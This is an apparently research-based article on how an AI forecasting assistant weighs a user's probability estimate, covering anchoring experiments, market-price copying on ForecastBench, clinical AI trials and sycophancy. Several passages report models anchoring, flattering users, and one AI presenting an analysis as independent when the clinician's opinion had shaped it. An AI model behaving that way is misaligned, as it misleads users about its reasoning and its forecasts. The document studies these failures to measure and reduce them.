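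That still leaves out the possibility that the two have read the same articles and understood them differently. Easwaran and colleagues discuss two meteorologists with identical weather data, and their method carries over to the merger. Suppose the press coverage, properly understood, supports either 60% or 90%, and these two readings are equally plausible at the outset. The assistant's 70% then amounts to a one-in-three belief in the more optimistic reading, and the user's 80% to a two-in-three belief. If they make their mistakes of interpretation independently, they should multiply their odds on the readings:

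1/2 × 2 = 1

The two readings are now equally likely, and the forecast is 75%. So here, multiplying odds gives the same answer as averaging.

If both had said 80%, the odds on the optimistic reading would be 4 to 1 and the forecast 84%. Agreement between two readers of the same evidence justifies some increase because it makes a misreading less likely. But multiplying the odds on the merger itself would give 94%, which is more than even a perfect reading of the coverage could support. If one party's readings are reliable and the other's aren't, then under this method the reliable one keeps its forecast. An assistant that reads press coverage much better than the user should therefore end up closer to 70% than to 75%.

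Opinions can also overlap because people have talked to each other. Suppose the assistant is at 80% and two of the user's colleagues, working separately from a 50% base rate, each arrive at 60%. The combined forecast is 90%. If the colleagues compare notes first, each should move to 69%. An assistant that then treats the two 69% forecasts as independent will reach 95%, because it has counted each colleague's evidence twice. Easwaran et al. suggest giving each 69% forecast half weight, which restores the 90%, but they leave open whether any simple rule handles partial overlap. Users can also double-count evidence if they treat the assistant's forecast as a second opinion when it already includes their own probability.

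### What GPT-4 and Claude 2 did with a crowd's forecast

An early experiment gave language models someone else's probability and compared their revised forecasts with a plain average of that probability and their original forecast. The second of two studies in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast every question three times. After each forecast, the researchers told the model the human participants' median forecast and asked it to revise its own "as you deem appropriate". They also told it that single forecasters rarely beat crowd medians but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to explain how it had balanced the two risks. Nobody knew the outcomes at the time.

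| Model | Brier score before | After seeing the median | Plain average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the median would have improved them more. When the median fell inside a model's forecast range, the range narrowed, from about 18 percentage points to 14 for GPT-4 and from about 12 to 8 for Claude 2.

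The further a model's initial forecast was from the median, the more the model tended to revise it (the correlation was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2). Schoenegger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models updated sensibly. It is weak evidence, because the correlation doesn't measure whether the models moved far enough. A model that always moved a tenth of the way to the median would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that always moved nine tenths of the way.

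The comparison with the plain average was exploratory, since the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance. It also treats each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although every three forecasts shared a question and therefore an outcome, so the results look more certain than they are. And the number came from a crowd in a tournament with 925 participants, after the crowd's members had been able to see its consensus, whereas one user's opinion is usually worth much less.

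There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models. Several later, related studies have looked at how well a mechanical blend of a model's forecast and a market price performs, and their results vary widely.

Tao and colleagues blended the average forecast of four models with the market's price. The models alone had a Brier score of 0.219 and the market 0.176. An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend that gave the models only a fifth of the weight scored 0.179. Weighting the two equally would have clearly improved the models' forecasts, but adopting the market price outright would have improved them more.

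*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that blending its system's forecasts with market prices improved accuracy on one set of questions but not on another. On heavily traded markets, whose prices were more accurate than the system's forecasts, the best blend gave the system about a third of the weight and beat both the system and the market. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). The best blend there gave the system 87% of the weight, with a plausible range from 42% to 100%. On questions the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights, the blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

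The type of crowd also matters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues' first study had found no significant difference between a group of models and a human crowd. The later paper attributes the different results to the crowds the models were compared with. Traders in a market bet repeatedly, react to each other and often know the subject, so their price is much harder to match than one-off judgements. An assistant should therefore ask where a user's 80% comes from. A figure from a busy market deserves far more weight than a hunch, although an assistant that only repeats the market price gives the user no new information.

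### The weight that past scores justify

All these results follow from one piece of algebra. For any weight *w* on the user, the Brier score of the blend equals

(1 − *w*) × assistant's score + *w* × user's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

where *D* is the average squared gap between their forecasts. The last term is the benefit of disagreement: when two forecasts differ, their errors partly cancel. The weight that gives the lowest score is

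*w* = 1/2 − (user's score − assistant's score) / (2*D*)

Suppose the assistant's Brier score is 0.18 and users' estimates are typically 20 points away from its forecasts, so that *D* is 0.04. If users also score 0.18, their estimates should get half the weight, and an assistant at 70% should move to 75% when a user says 80%. If users score 0.20, their estimates should get a quarter of the weight, and the assistant should move to 72.5%. At 0.22 or worse, they should get none. Users who forecast somewhat worse than the assistant can therefore still improve its forecasts, as long as their score is less than 0.04 above its own.

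In Tao and colleagues' data, the models' average scored 0.043 worse than the market, and the blends' scores imply that *D* was only about 0.034. With these values, the formula gives the models a negative weight, which is why every blend did worse than the market alone.

This is the same weight that the simple regression of forecast errors on user estimates would give, and estimating it takes just as many resolved questions. A more serious limitation is that it is the best *constant* weight, averaged over users who knew something and users who didn't. If a quarter of users have excellent private information and the others have none, a constant weight will be too low for the first group and too high for the rest.

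People make this mistake when they receive advice from algorithms. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong gave online participants an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and information that the algorithm sometimes lacked. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with about the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. This made their prediction errors 20% to 61% larger.

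Suppose the assistant says 30% and the user always goes halfway between the assistant's number and their own. A user with an unpublished letter that supports 90% will say 60%, which is far too low. Another user, with only a feeling that the chance is 60%, will say 45% when they should have accepted 30%. If the assistant then goes halfway from its own 30% to the first user's 60%, it ends at 45%, because the user and the assistant have each discounted the letter.

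Participants in the study's second experiment were told which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it. That alone reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging at all, and had them depart from the algorithm only because of what they privately knew. This reduced error by 34%.

A user who sees the assistant's 70% and its reasons and still says 80% may have private information, or may only be overconfident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information. Distrust of the AI mattered less.

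### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

These results suggest that "What do you think the chance is?" is a poor question to ask a user. To answer it, the user has to assess all the public evidence, which the assistant has probably assessed better, and then add whatever they privately know. Their answer mixes that useful private information with their errors about the public evidence.

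*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people instead for a private information adjustment, which is how far the algorithm should change its prediction to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. The paper proves that when people make random errors, this leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a direct forecast. If people were perfectly consistent, the two questions would work equally well, because the algorithm could exactly subtract the part of their forecast based on information it already uses.

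A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose users' private information would typically justify moving a forecast by about 10 points, up or down. When users forecast directly, they also make random errors of about 15 points in reading the public evidence and 5 points in judging their private information. A user then says 80% when the assistant is at 70%. Of the variation in such gaps, only

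10² / (10² + 15² + 5²) = 29%

comes from private information, so the assistant should move about 3 points. If the user is asked only for the adjustment and says "10 points higher", the 15-point error never arises. The share is now 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, and the assistant should move 8 points. The typical error that remains is 4.5 points instead of 8.5.

The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's errors about public information and shrinks with their errors about private information. If users in the example misjudged what they privately knew by 20 points, the remaining errors would be almost the same, at 8.9 and 9.3 points. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's controlled experiments with students and online workers supported their predictions.

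Their work concerned predictions of quantities. When the prediction is a probability, the same evidence moves it by different amounts from different starting points, so the assistant should ask what its current forecast ought to become, and convert the answer to odds if it later has to apply the adjustment to a revised forecast. A demand algorithm has a short list of inputs, but the user has no list of what a language model has read, so the assistant has to provide one. It might say, "In forecasting 70%, I took into account the regulator's request for documents, the lenders' public commitments, and how often similar deals close late. Do you know anything that isn't on this list, and if so, what should my forecast become?"

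If the user answers "no, it's just my feeling", the assistant has good reason to stay close to 70%. If the user names a fact, the assistant can weigh that claim directly and should not also add the user's adjustment for it. The adjustment is most useful when the user can't share the reason. The deal lawyer who may not disclose what she knows can still say that it would move her from 70% to 80%. This is far more informative than 80% alone, because it separates her private knowledge from her opinion of the news.

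However, the user has to see the assistant's forecast to answer the question, which may pull their own estimate toward the assistant's. A developer who wants an independent estimate for later analysis would have to collect it before showing the forecast.

### When experts' adjustments help

For decades, companies have asked staff to adjust computer forecasts, so we have a good deal of evidence about which adjustments improve them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. Software produced a first forecast for each product, and planners could change it to reflect things like a coming promotion. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. As mentioned earlier, this is a reason not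 to assume that small updates are good ones.

A working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), shows how often planners moved a forecast in the direction of actual sales. It calls a change large if it was above the median for changes in the same direction at that company.

| Companies | Small, upward | Large, upward | Small, downward | Large, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
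| Three manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| One retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

The researchers suggest that planners make a large change only when they have information they consider reliable. The small upward changes probably reflect a general feeling that the software is a bit off. These changes did little better than a coin flip at the manufacturers and worse at the retailer. Earlier laboratory work cited in the paper found that people adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information, apparently because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that these were losing them money.

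A large adjustment shouldn't be accepted in full just because it is large, though. Planners' forecasts became more biased as their changes grew, because they gave too much weight to whatever they thought was important. At the manufacturers, upward changes raised the average percentage error from 29% to 40%, though the median error fell slightly, while downward changes cut the average error from 47% to 27%. Planners generally hope for higher sales, so this fits the earlier point that a claim against the user's wishes is stronger evidence than one that matches them.

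A user who says 80% without giving a reason, when the assistant's forecast is 70%, looks more like a planner making a small change than one responding to a promotion. If the user had said 97%, the assistant would have better reason to suspect private information, and should ask about it before changing its forecast. It shouldn't automatically trust large gaps, because a user who wanted a particular answer could then get it by exaggerating. The planners were also professionals forecasting sales, often with access to customers and promotion schedules, and a typical user may well have less to go on.

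### Testing whether users know something more

A developer can check whether a group of users knows things the assistant doesn't by comparing cases the assistant can't tell apart. Suppose the assistant forecast 70% on 200 past questions, with essentially the same information on each, and the user's estimate was above 70% on 100 of them and below on the other 100. If users add nothing, the events should happen about equally often in both halves. If 80 happen in the first half and 60 in the second, users are distinguishing cases that the assistant can't. The standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

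With smaller samples, the developer can shuffle the user estimates among the matching questions many times and see how often a random assignment predicts the outcomes as well as the real one does. If random assignments rarely do, the users were contributing useful information.

The test works even if users are worse forecasters than the assistant overall. Their average Brier score might be terrible because they misread public evidence, yet within a set of matching cases their estimates could still separate the deals that close from those that don't. The developer can also run the test separately for different kinds of user and question. If only estimates from people working on a deal turn out to carry information about mergers, the assistant can give weight to those and keep its own forecast when anyone else offers one. This avoids applying the same weight to every estimate, which makes people's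 forecasts much less accurate.

Matching cases are hard to find for a language model. An algorithm that predicts demand from five numbers will often receive the same five numbers again, but no two mergers come with the same news coverage. Grouping questions only by the assistant's forecast is easier and still shows whether users' estimates could improve that forecast, but not why. The assistant may give two mergers a 70% chance based on very different public evidence, so users who correctly judge one more likely than the other may have private information, or may have noticed something in the news that the assistant misread. If the assistant misread the news, the developer should improve how it reads as well as how it responds to users.

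## Anchoring on the user's number

Suppose that, judging by past scores, a typical user's estimate should get a quarter of the weight. If the assistant gives a merger a 70% chance and a user says 80%, the assistant should move to 72.5%. If it moves to 77% instead, the extra 4.5 points are anchoring, which means moving further toward a number than its value as evidence justifies.

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question and should not have affected their answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) ran similar tests on six small, older language models and found that higher numbers usually raised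 their answers too, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

A user's estimate is harder to judge than a wheel, because some movement toward it may be right.

### Would a random number do the same?

An evaluator can separate the two by checking whether an uninformative number would have moved the forecast as much. The evaluator asks about the merger in three sets of separate conversations, and only one sentence differs between the sets. The figures here are invented.

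| What the user adds | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| "A random number generator just gave me 80%." | 73% |
| "I think 80%." | 77% |

The random number should not have moved the forecast at all, so those 3 points are anchoring. The user's estimate moved it by 7 points. Of these, 2.5 were justified and about 3 would have followed any mention of 80%. The remaining 1.5 suggest that the assistant overrates the user's judgement. The split is approximate, since the effects may not add up, but it is useful because the two errors need different remedies. Hiding the number would deal with the anchoring, but correcting the assistant's overrating of users would require a better estimate of how much they know.

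The wording of the random number can affect how much anchoring a test finds. If the evaluator asks whether the chance is higher or lower than 80%, the assistant could reasonably infer that someone chose 80% because it was plausible, which makes the number informative. But if the number is too obviously irrelevant, the test can miss anchoring. An assistant might ignore raffle ticket 80 but still move toward "80%", in which case a test with raffle tickets would underestimate anchoring.

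The evaluator should also try a random number below the forecast. If a random 80% and a random 20% both raise the forecast by 3 points, the extra sentence caused the increase, not the number in it. As in the test with irrelevant claims, each version needs about 20 runs.

### Experiments on language models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Sixty of the questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the answer itself. The other 40 came after an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers usually asked each version 100 times.

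For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers divided the gap between a model's typical answers after a high and a low number by the gap between the two numbers. The resulting index is 0 if the numbers have no effect and 1 if the answers are as far apart as the numbers. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. GPT-4o scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 0.28, while two of the small models scored just over 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between the answers was statistically significant. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

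| Model | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 33% | 5% | 22% |

Across all 11 models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the models couldn't answer and that readily produced the effect. Some of the movement on the higher-or-lower questions may also have been a sensible response to a hint. The slot-machine sentences contain no hint, but the measure ignores direction, so a question could count as anchored even if the answers moved away from the number.

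Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran a better-controlled version of the random-number test. Before each of 100 estimation questions, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a low or a high number. The control prompts replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length, so no other part of the sentence could cause a difference. The models chose from nine possible answers, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random orderings of the options.

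All four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, shifted their answers toward the number, whether it was low or high. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average answer fell by 14% of the range of options after a low number and rose by 20% after a high one. In the corresponding Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%. The Qwen model shifted more than its base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. The Llama model shifted more than its base model after low numbers but less after high ones.

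Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by two of them, which found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A forecasting assistant is therefore likely to anchor most on questions where it has found little evidence. A well-informed user's estimate also deserves the most weight on these questions, so a large change in the forecast isn't proof of anchoring, and the random number is still needed to distinguish anchoring from reasonable updating.

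Step-by-step reasoning seems to help. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' study had the lowest overall rates, but they were also among the largest and most capable, so reasoning may not have been the cause. Experiments in medicine, described below, varied the amount of reasoning within one model and got mixed results.

All of these questions asked for quantities, not probabilities of future events, and most of the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Researchers' choices can also lead to different conclusions, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrated by running 2,430 versions of one anchoring test. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances to the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. A developer who wants to know how much an assistant anchors should therefore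 test that assistant, with its usual prompts, on forecasting questions.

### ForecastBench's supplied prices

ForecastBench shows what models do with someone else's number on real forecasting questions. For its tournament leaderboard, the benchmark's own prompts for market questions include the forecast from the market or platform that supplied the question, usually as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. All of these forecasts are called prices here. The prompts for the baseline leaderboard leave the prices out.

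In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best language model on the market questions, although several newer models had joined the leaderboard since its release. It had mostly copied the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and its median distance from them was half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price.

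Copying worked because the prices were accurate, though a current price would have served a forecaster better than one from ten days earlier. But copying made the leaderboard a poor guide to forecasting ability. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year with prices in the prompt and by 0.036 a year without them.

In a post dated 21 August 2026, the pseudonymous forum author Dominus used ForecastBench's public data and scoring code to measure how much seeing the prices improved forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, using the Brier index (higher is better). The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, little better than a constant 50% forecast, and 68.1 with it. Scores improved in 29 of the 30 runs. Submitting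 the price unchanged as the forecast would have scored 70.93.

The models gained a great deal from the price, but they would have scored higher by copying it exactly, because their changes made the forecasts worse on average. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than 70.93, the score for copying the price. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, improved on that score by 4.67 points, and Cassi's system improved on it by 5.67.

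Dominus cautions that outside teams don't publish their prompts, so an entry that closely matches the market may have copied the supplied price, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar figure independently. The paired runs don't have this problem, because the price in the prompt is the only difference between them.

### The echo baseline

The 70.93 is an echo baseline. If the assistant used the user's number well, its score with that number should be at least as good as both this baseline and its score without the number.

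Two other studies allow the same comparison. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on ForecastBench's market questions with and without the market price, and with and without search. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast 856 markets on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The prompts compared here included news and the previous call's transcript, with or without the market price. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The first row is converted from Dominus's figures. The rows use different questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

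| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price | Echo baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models | 0.235 | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5.1 on earnings calls | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.140 |

Every forecaster improved when it was given the price, but only AIA Forecaster with search beat the echo baseline. It had already beaten the price without being given it, which suggests that it had found information the price didn't reflect. The others would have done better by copying the price, so they gave it too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring.

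An assistant that talks to individual users could fail the same comparison in the other direction. Suppose it scores 0.18 on its own, its users' estimates score 0.24, and it scores 0.22 after seeing those estimates. It beats the echo baseline, but it would have scored better by ignoring the users. An evaluator who compared it only with the echo baseline would miss this, so evaluators should also report the assistant's score without the users' estimates.

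An assistant that copies a number gets the same score as that number. Copying the price in a liquid (heavily traded) market does little harm to accuracy, because traders correct each other's mistakes and few forecasters can improve on the result. Nobody has corrected the user's number in this way. In the example, an assistant that copied its users would see its score go from 0.18 to 0.24.

Copying a user's number is also more misleading than copying a market price, which at least gives the user an accurate number they didn't produce. If a user gives the merger an 80% chance and the assistant repeats that number, the user learns nothing new but may take it as confirmation. With a 50% base rate, a user who treated the repeated number as an independent forecast would multiply the odds and go from 80% to 94%.

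Even when copying a market is harmless, it hides how well the assistant forecasts without one. A firm that chose an assistant for its high score on questions with a market might find that the assistant adds little when forecasting a merger that nobody is betting on.

The echo baseline depends on how difficult the questions are, so it must come from the same questions as the assistant's score. Dominus also calculated the score for copying the newer prices from the day forecasts were due. That score fell from 76.31 in April 2026 to 72.26 in August as the pool of questions changed.

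### When the AI sees a doctor's diagnosis first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first gave their own diagnoses and next steps, using ordinary references and search engines, and pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI then gave an analysis that was supposed to be independent, followed by a comparison of the two opinions.

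| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians, with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Clinicians, with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.) Both groups did significantly better with the AI than clinicians did without it. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

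The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers. After the trial, the researchers used 58 cases, half from each group, to check whether it had done so. When the AI had seen the clinician's answers, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not seen any answers, only 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses that a clinician in the other group had given for the same case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

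This check was exploratory and used only two of the six cases, but a larger study supports its result. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate the trial's cases. The AI listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8% of runs when it had not seen them and in 79% when it had.

More overlap isn't necessarily anchoring, since a doctor's opinion is evidence and can remind the AI of a condition it had overlooked. Lopez and colleagues tested when this influence helped, using 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, with 20 runs per case. When they showed the models an expert's reasoning, which included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20 percentage points more often. When they showed reasoning that left it out, the models listed it 5 points less often on average,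 and GPT-4o listed it 30 points less often. The gain from experts is partly repetition, because a model could get it just by copying the expert's list.

The same study gives better evidence on reasoning, because it varied how much some models reasoned. Misleading input made GPT-5 list the right diagnosis 10 percentage points less often with no reasoning, and 2 to 4 points less often with more reasoning. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. It also made GPT-5 harder to correct. When GPT-5 had chosen the wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it switched 86% of the time without reasoning, but only 26% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

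In diagnosis, the patient already has the condition when the doctor names it, and the AI can compare each suggestion with the symptoms. A user's 80% is a single number about something that hasn't happened yet, and it gives the AI nothing to check. These studies show that a model can present an analysis as independent when the user's opinion has influenced it, but they can't show how far a user's probability would move a forecast.

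### Warnings and labels

The simplest safeguard is to tell the assistant not to let the user's number influence it, but a similar instruction wasn't enough in Everett and colleagues' trial. General advice doesn't seem to help. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully before answering, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 35% to 37% in one and from 40% to 43% in the other. Having the models set out a standard for their thinking before answering cut the share from 35% to 25% in one model but didn't help the other.

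Telling the model what kind of number it has been given seems to work better. When Kim and colleagues included the market price as ordinary text, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.167. When they told the model to treat the price as a prior and update it using the news and transcript, the score improved to 0.147. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. In all three models they tried it on, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input without reducing the benefit of expert input.

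Neither label suits every user. It would be wrong to tell the assistant that a hunch is a good prior, or that a deal lawyer lacks confidence. In Lopez and colleagues' study, the models could still recognise good reasoning from an expert described as unsure, because they could check it against the case. When the user gives only a number, the assistant has no reasoning to check, so a warning might make it discount the lawyer's 80% as much as anyone else's.

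### Forecasting before seeing the number

If the assistant commits to a forecast before it learns the user's estimate, the estimate can't influence that forecast. In the trial, the AI's first opinions rarely contained all of a clinician's diagnoses, and Lopez and colleagues recommend that models that conform easily give an opinion before seeing the user's. The first forecast also lets the developer measure the update. If the assistant forecasts 70% before seeing the user's 80% and 77% afterwards, the developer can compare the 7-point update with the 2.5 points that the user's estimate justified.

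Forecasting before seeing the user's number protects only the first forecast. When the assistant revises, it can still anchor on that number, or give it too little weight when it is good. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 also forecast first, but their revised forecasts after seeing the crowd's median were less accurate than a plain average of that median and their first forecasts.

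The assistant's own first forecast may also become an anchor. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reports that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, and then asking how confident the model is, improves calibration by up to 26%. That result concerns confidence in answers, not updates, but it suggests that an assistant that has already said 70% might give too little weight to a letter the user shares afterwards. A developer could test this by giving the letter to one copy of the assistant that has already made a forecast and to another that hasn't.

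Many users will also open with their number: "I think there's an 80% chance this closes on time. What do you think?" The assistant then cannot forecast before seeing it unless software intervenes.

### Removing the number and keeping the facts

Software can remove the user's number from the message before the forecasting model sees it. Suppose the user writes, "Our lawyer says 80%, because the regulator's staff have finished their review." The model would see and weigh only the lawyer's claim that the staff have finished their review.

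The best evidence for removing the number comes from experiments that compare prompts with and without one. Owusu and colleagues' control prompts did almost exactly this, and the answers differed from those given with the number in view. But there doesn't seem to be a direct test of removing users' estimates from forecasting conversations, and the editing is harder than it sounds:

- "Almost certain" is an estimate without a number in it. If it stays, it may influence the forecast too.
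- Some numbers are facts. An offer of $80 a share, or a vote of 80% of shareholders in favour, has to stay.
- The choice of facts reflects the user's opinion. Someone at 80% will probably mention more reasons for the merger to close than reasons for it to fail, and editing can't restore what they left out.

Removing a number also discards any useful information it carries. In ForecastBench's paired runs, leaving out the market price lowered the models' scores by about 16 points on the index. The software should therefore save the number and its source, make an independent forecast, and then combine the two.

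### Using a fresh instance

If the user has already mentioned 80% several times, a new forecast in the same conversation won't be independent. A fresh instance, which is a separate run of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, receives the question and the relevant facts, does its own research and returns a forecast. The AI was in much the same position when clinicians heard its opinion first, because they started a new conversation for each case.

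The user's number can still reach a fresh instance indirectly. An assistant with a memory of past conversations may retrieve it, and a summary written by an instance that has seen the number may be biased toward it. If the number came from a public source, the assistant may also find it online. For some tests, the AIA Forecaster team had to block prediction-market websites to keep the system from finding market prices.

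A fresh instance of the model has the same training as the first and will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Averaging forecasts from several instances does help with random error. *AIA Forecaster* found that averaging ten independent forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114.

Averaging doesn't remove anchoring if every instance has seen the user's number, because their forecasts all tend to move in the same direction. Lopez and colleagues measured how often models repeated a clinician's harmful recommendations, then counted only those that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. The share of potentially fatal recommendations that models repeated fell from 32% to 5% on average, but GPT-4o still repeated 30% of them because it made the same mistake in most runs.

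### Showing both forecasts

Once the assistant has made an independent forecast, it can show it along with the revised one. For the merger, it might say, "My forecast was 70% before I considered your estimate. Estimates like yours have slightly improved my forecasts in the past, so I've moved to 73%. Is your 80% based on something specific?" The user can then see how much their number changed the forecast and is less likely to mistake the 73% for an independent opinion.

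Everett and colleagues' system did something similar by listing where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed. Both groups in their trial improved, whereas an earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified model found no significant improvement. That is encouraging, but the new system differed in several ways and its participants had more experience with AI, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of showing both opinions. The system also left out the list of agreements and disagreements in 10% of the cases where the clinician went first. It is safer for software to store and display the two forecasts than to rely on the model to do so.

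An explanation of the change is useful only if it gives the actual cause. A model that has anchored on 80% can easily produce plausible reasons for moving to 77%, and the AI in the trial presented its analysis as independent when it wasn't. A user can check an explanation that includes a new fact, but not a statement that they "raise a good point."

A fixed formula avoids this problem when the user has supplied only a number. If the 80% gets a quarter of the weight and the 70% gets the rest, software can calculate 72.5%, and the formula is the explanation. Kim and colleagues got their best result, a score of 0.139, from a blend with 70% of the weight on the market and 30% on GPT-5.1's updated forecast. The model's forecast alone scored 0.147 and the market alone scored 0.140, so the gain over the market was too small to mean much.

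*AIA Forecaster* also compared a simple average of ten forecasts with a model's judgement. The average scored 0.114. A model that read the ten forecasts and reasoned to a final one did worse, at 0.117. When the model searched for evidence on the points where the forecasts disagreed, and replaced the average only if it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125. So if the assistant's forecast is 70% and the user's is 80%, reconsidering the two numbers is unlikely to help, but searching for evidence on the points where they disagree might.

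## Deference to the user and updating on evidence

Suppose the assistant gives the merger a 70% chance of closing on time, the user writes "I believe it will," and the assistant raises its estimate to 80%. It may have given the user's belief too much weight as evidence, or it may have agreed because people like agreement and its training rewarded that. If the user knows nothing special, both would be sycophancy, meaning agreement beyond what the user's evidence supports. The user sees the same 80% either way, but the developer needs to know the cause, because a fix for flattery could also stop the assistant from learning from users who do know something.

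*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) distinguishes a model that revises its answer because of new evidence or a good argument, which is rational, from one that revises because the user sounds certain, which is a response to social pressure. The distinction is clear in principle, but a bare opinion is harder to classify. It may be weak evidence even though it gives the model no reasoning to check, since the user may have reasons they haven't given.

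### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Many tests of sycophancy measure how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks. The paper also notes that how sycophantic a model looks can depend on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion.

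Counting changed answers doesn't show whether the changes were justified, and changing an answer is correct when the user gives a good reason. The count also misses any change in probability that doesn't cross 50%, however large. A move from 51% to 49% counts as a change from yes to no, but a move from 55% to 95% because the user sounded confident isn't counted. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, even if it ignores evidence such as a letter from the regulator.

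### The same opinion from nobody, a stranger and the user

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked for probabilities instead, and varied whose opinion the prompt contained. Each prompt described a situation and a piece of evidence. One version included no opinion about the outcome, another said that a stranger with a common first name believed it would occur, and a third said that the user believed it would. If the stranger's opinion shifts a model's probability as much as the user's does, the model is responding to opinions in general. Any additional shift when the opinion is the user's suggests sycophancy.

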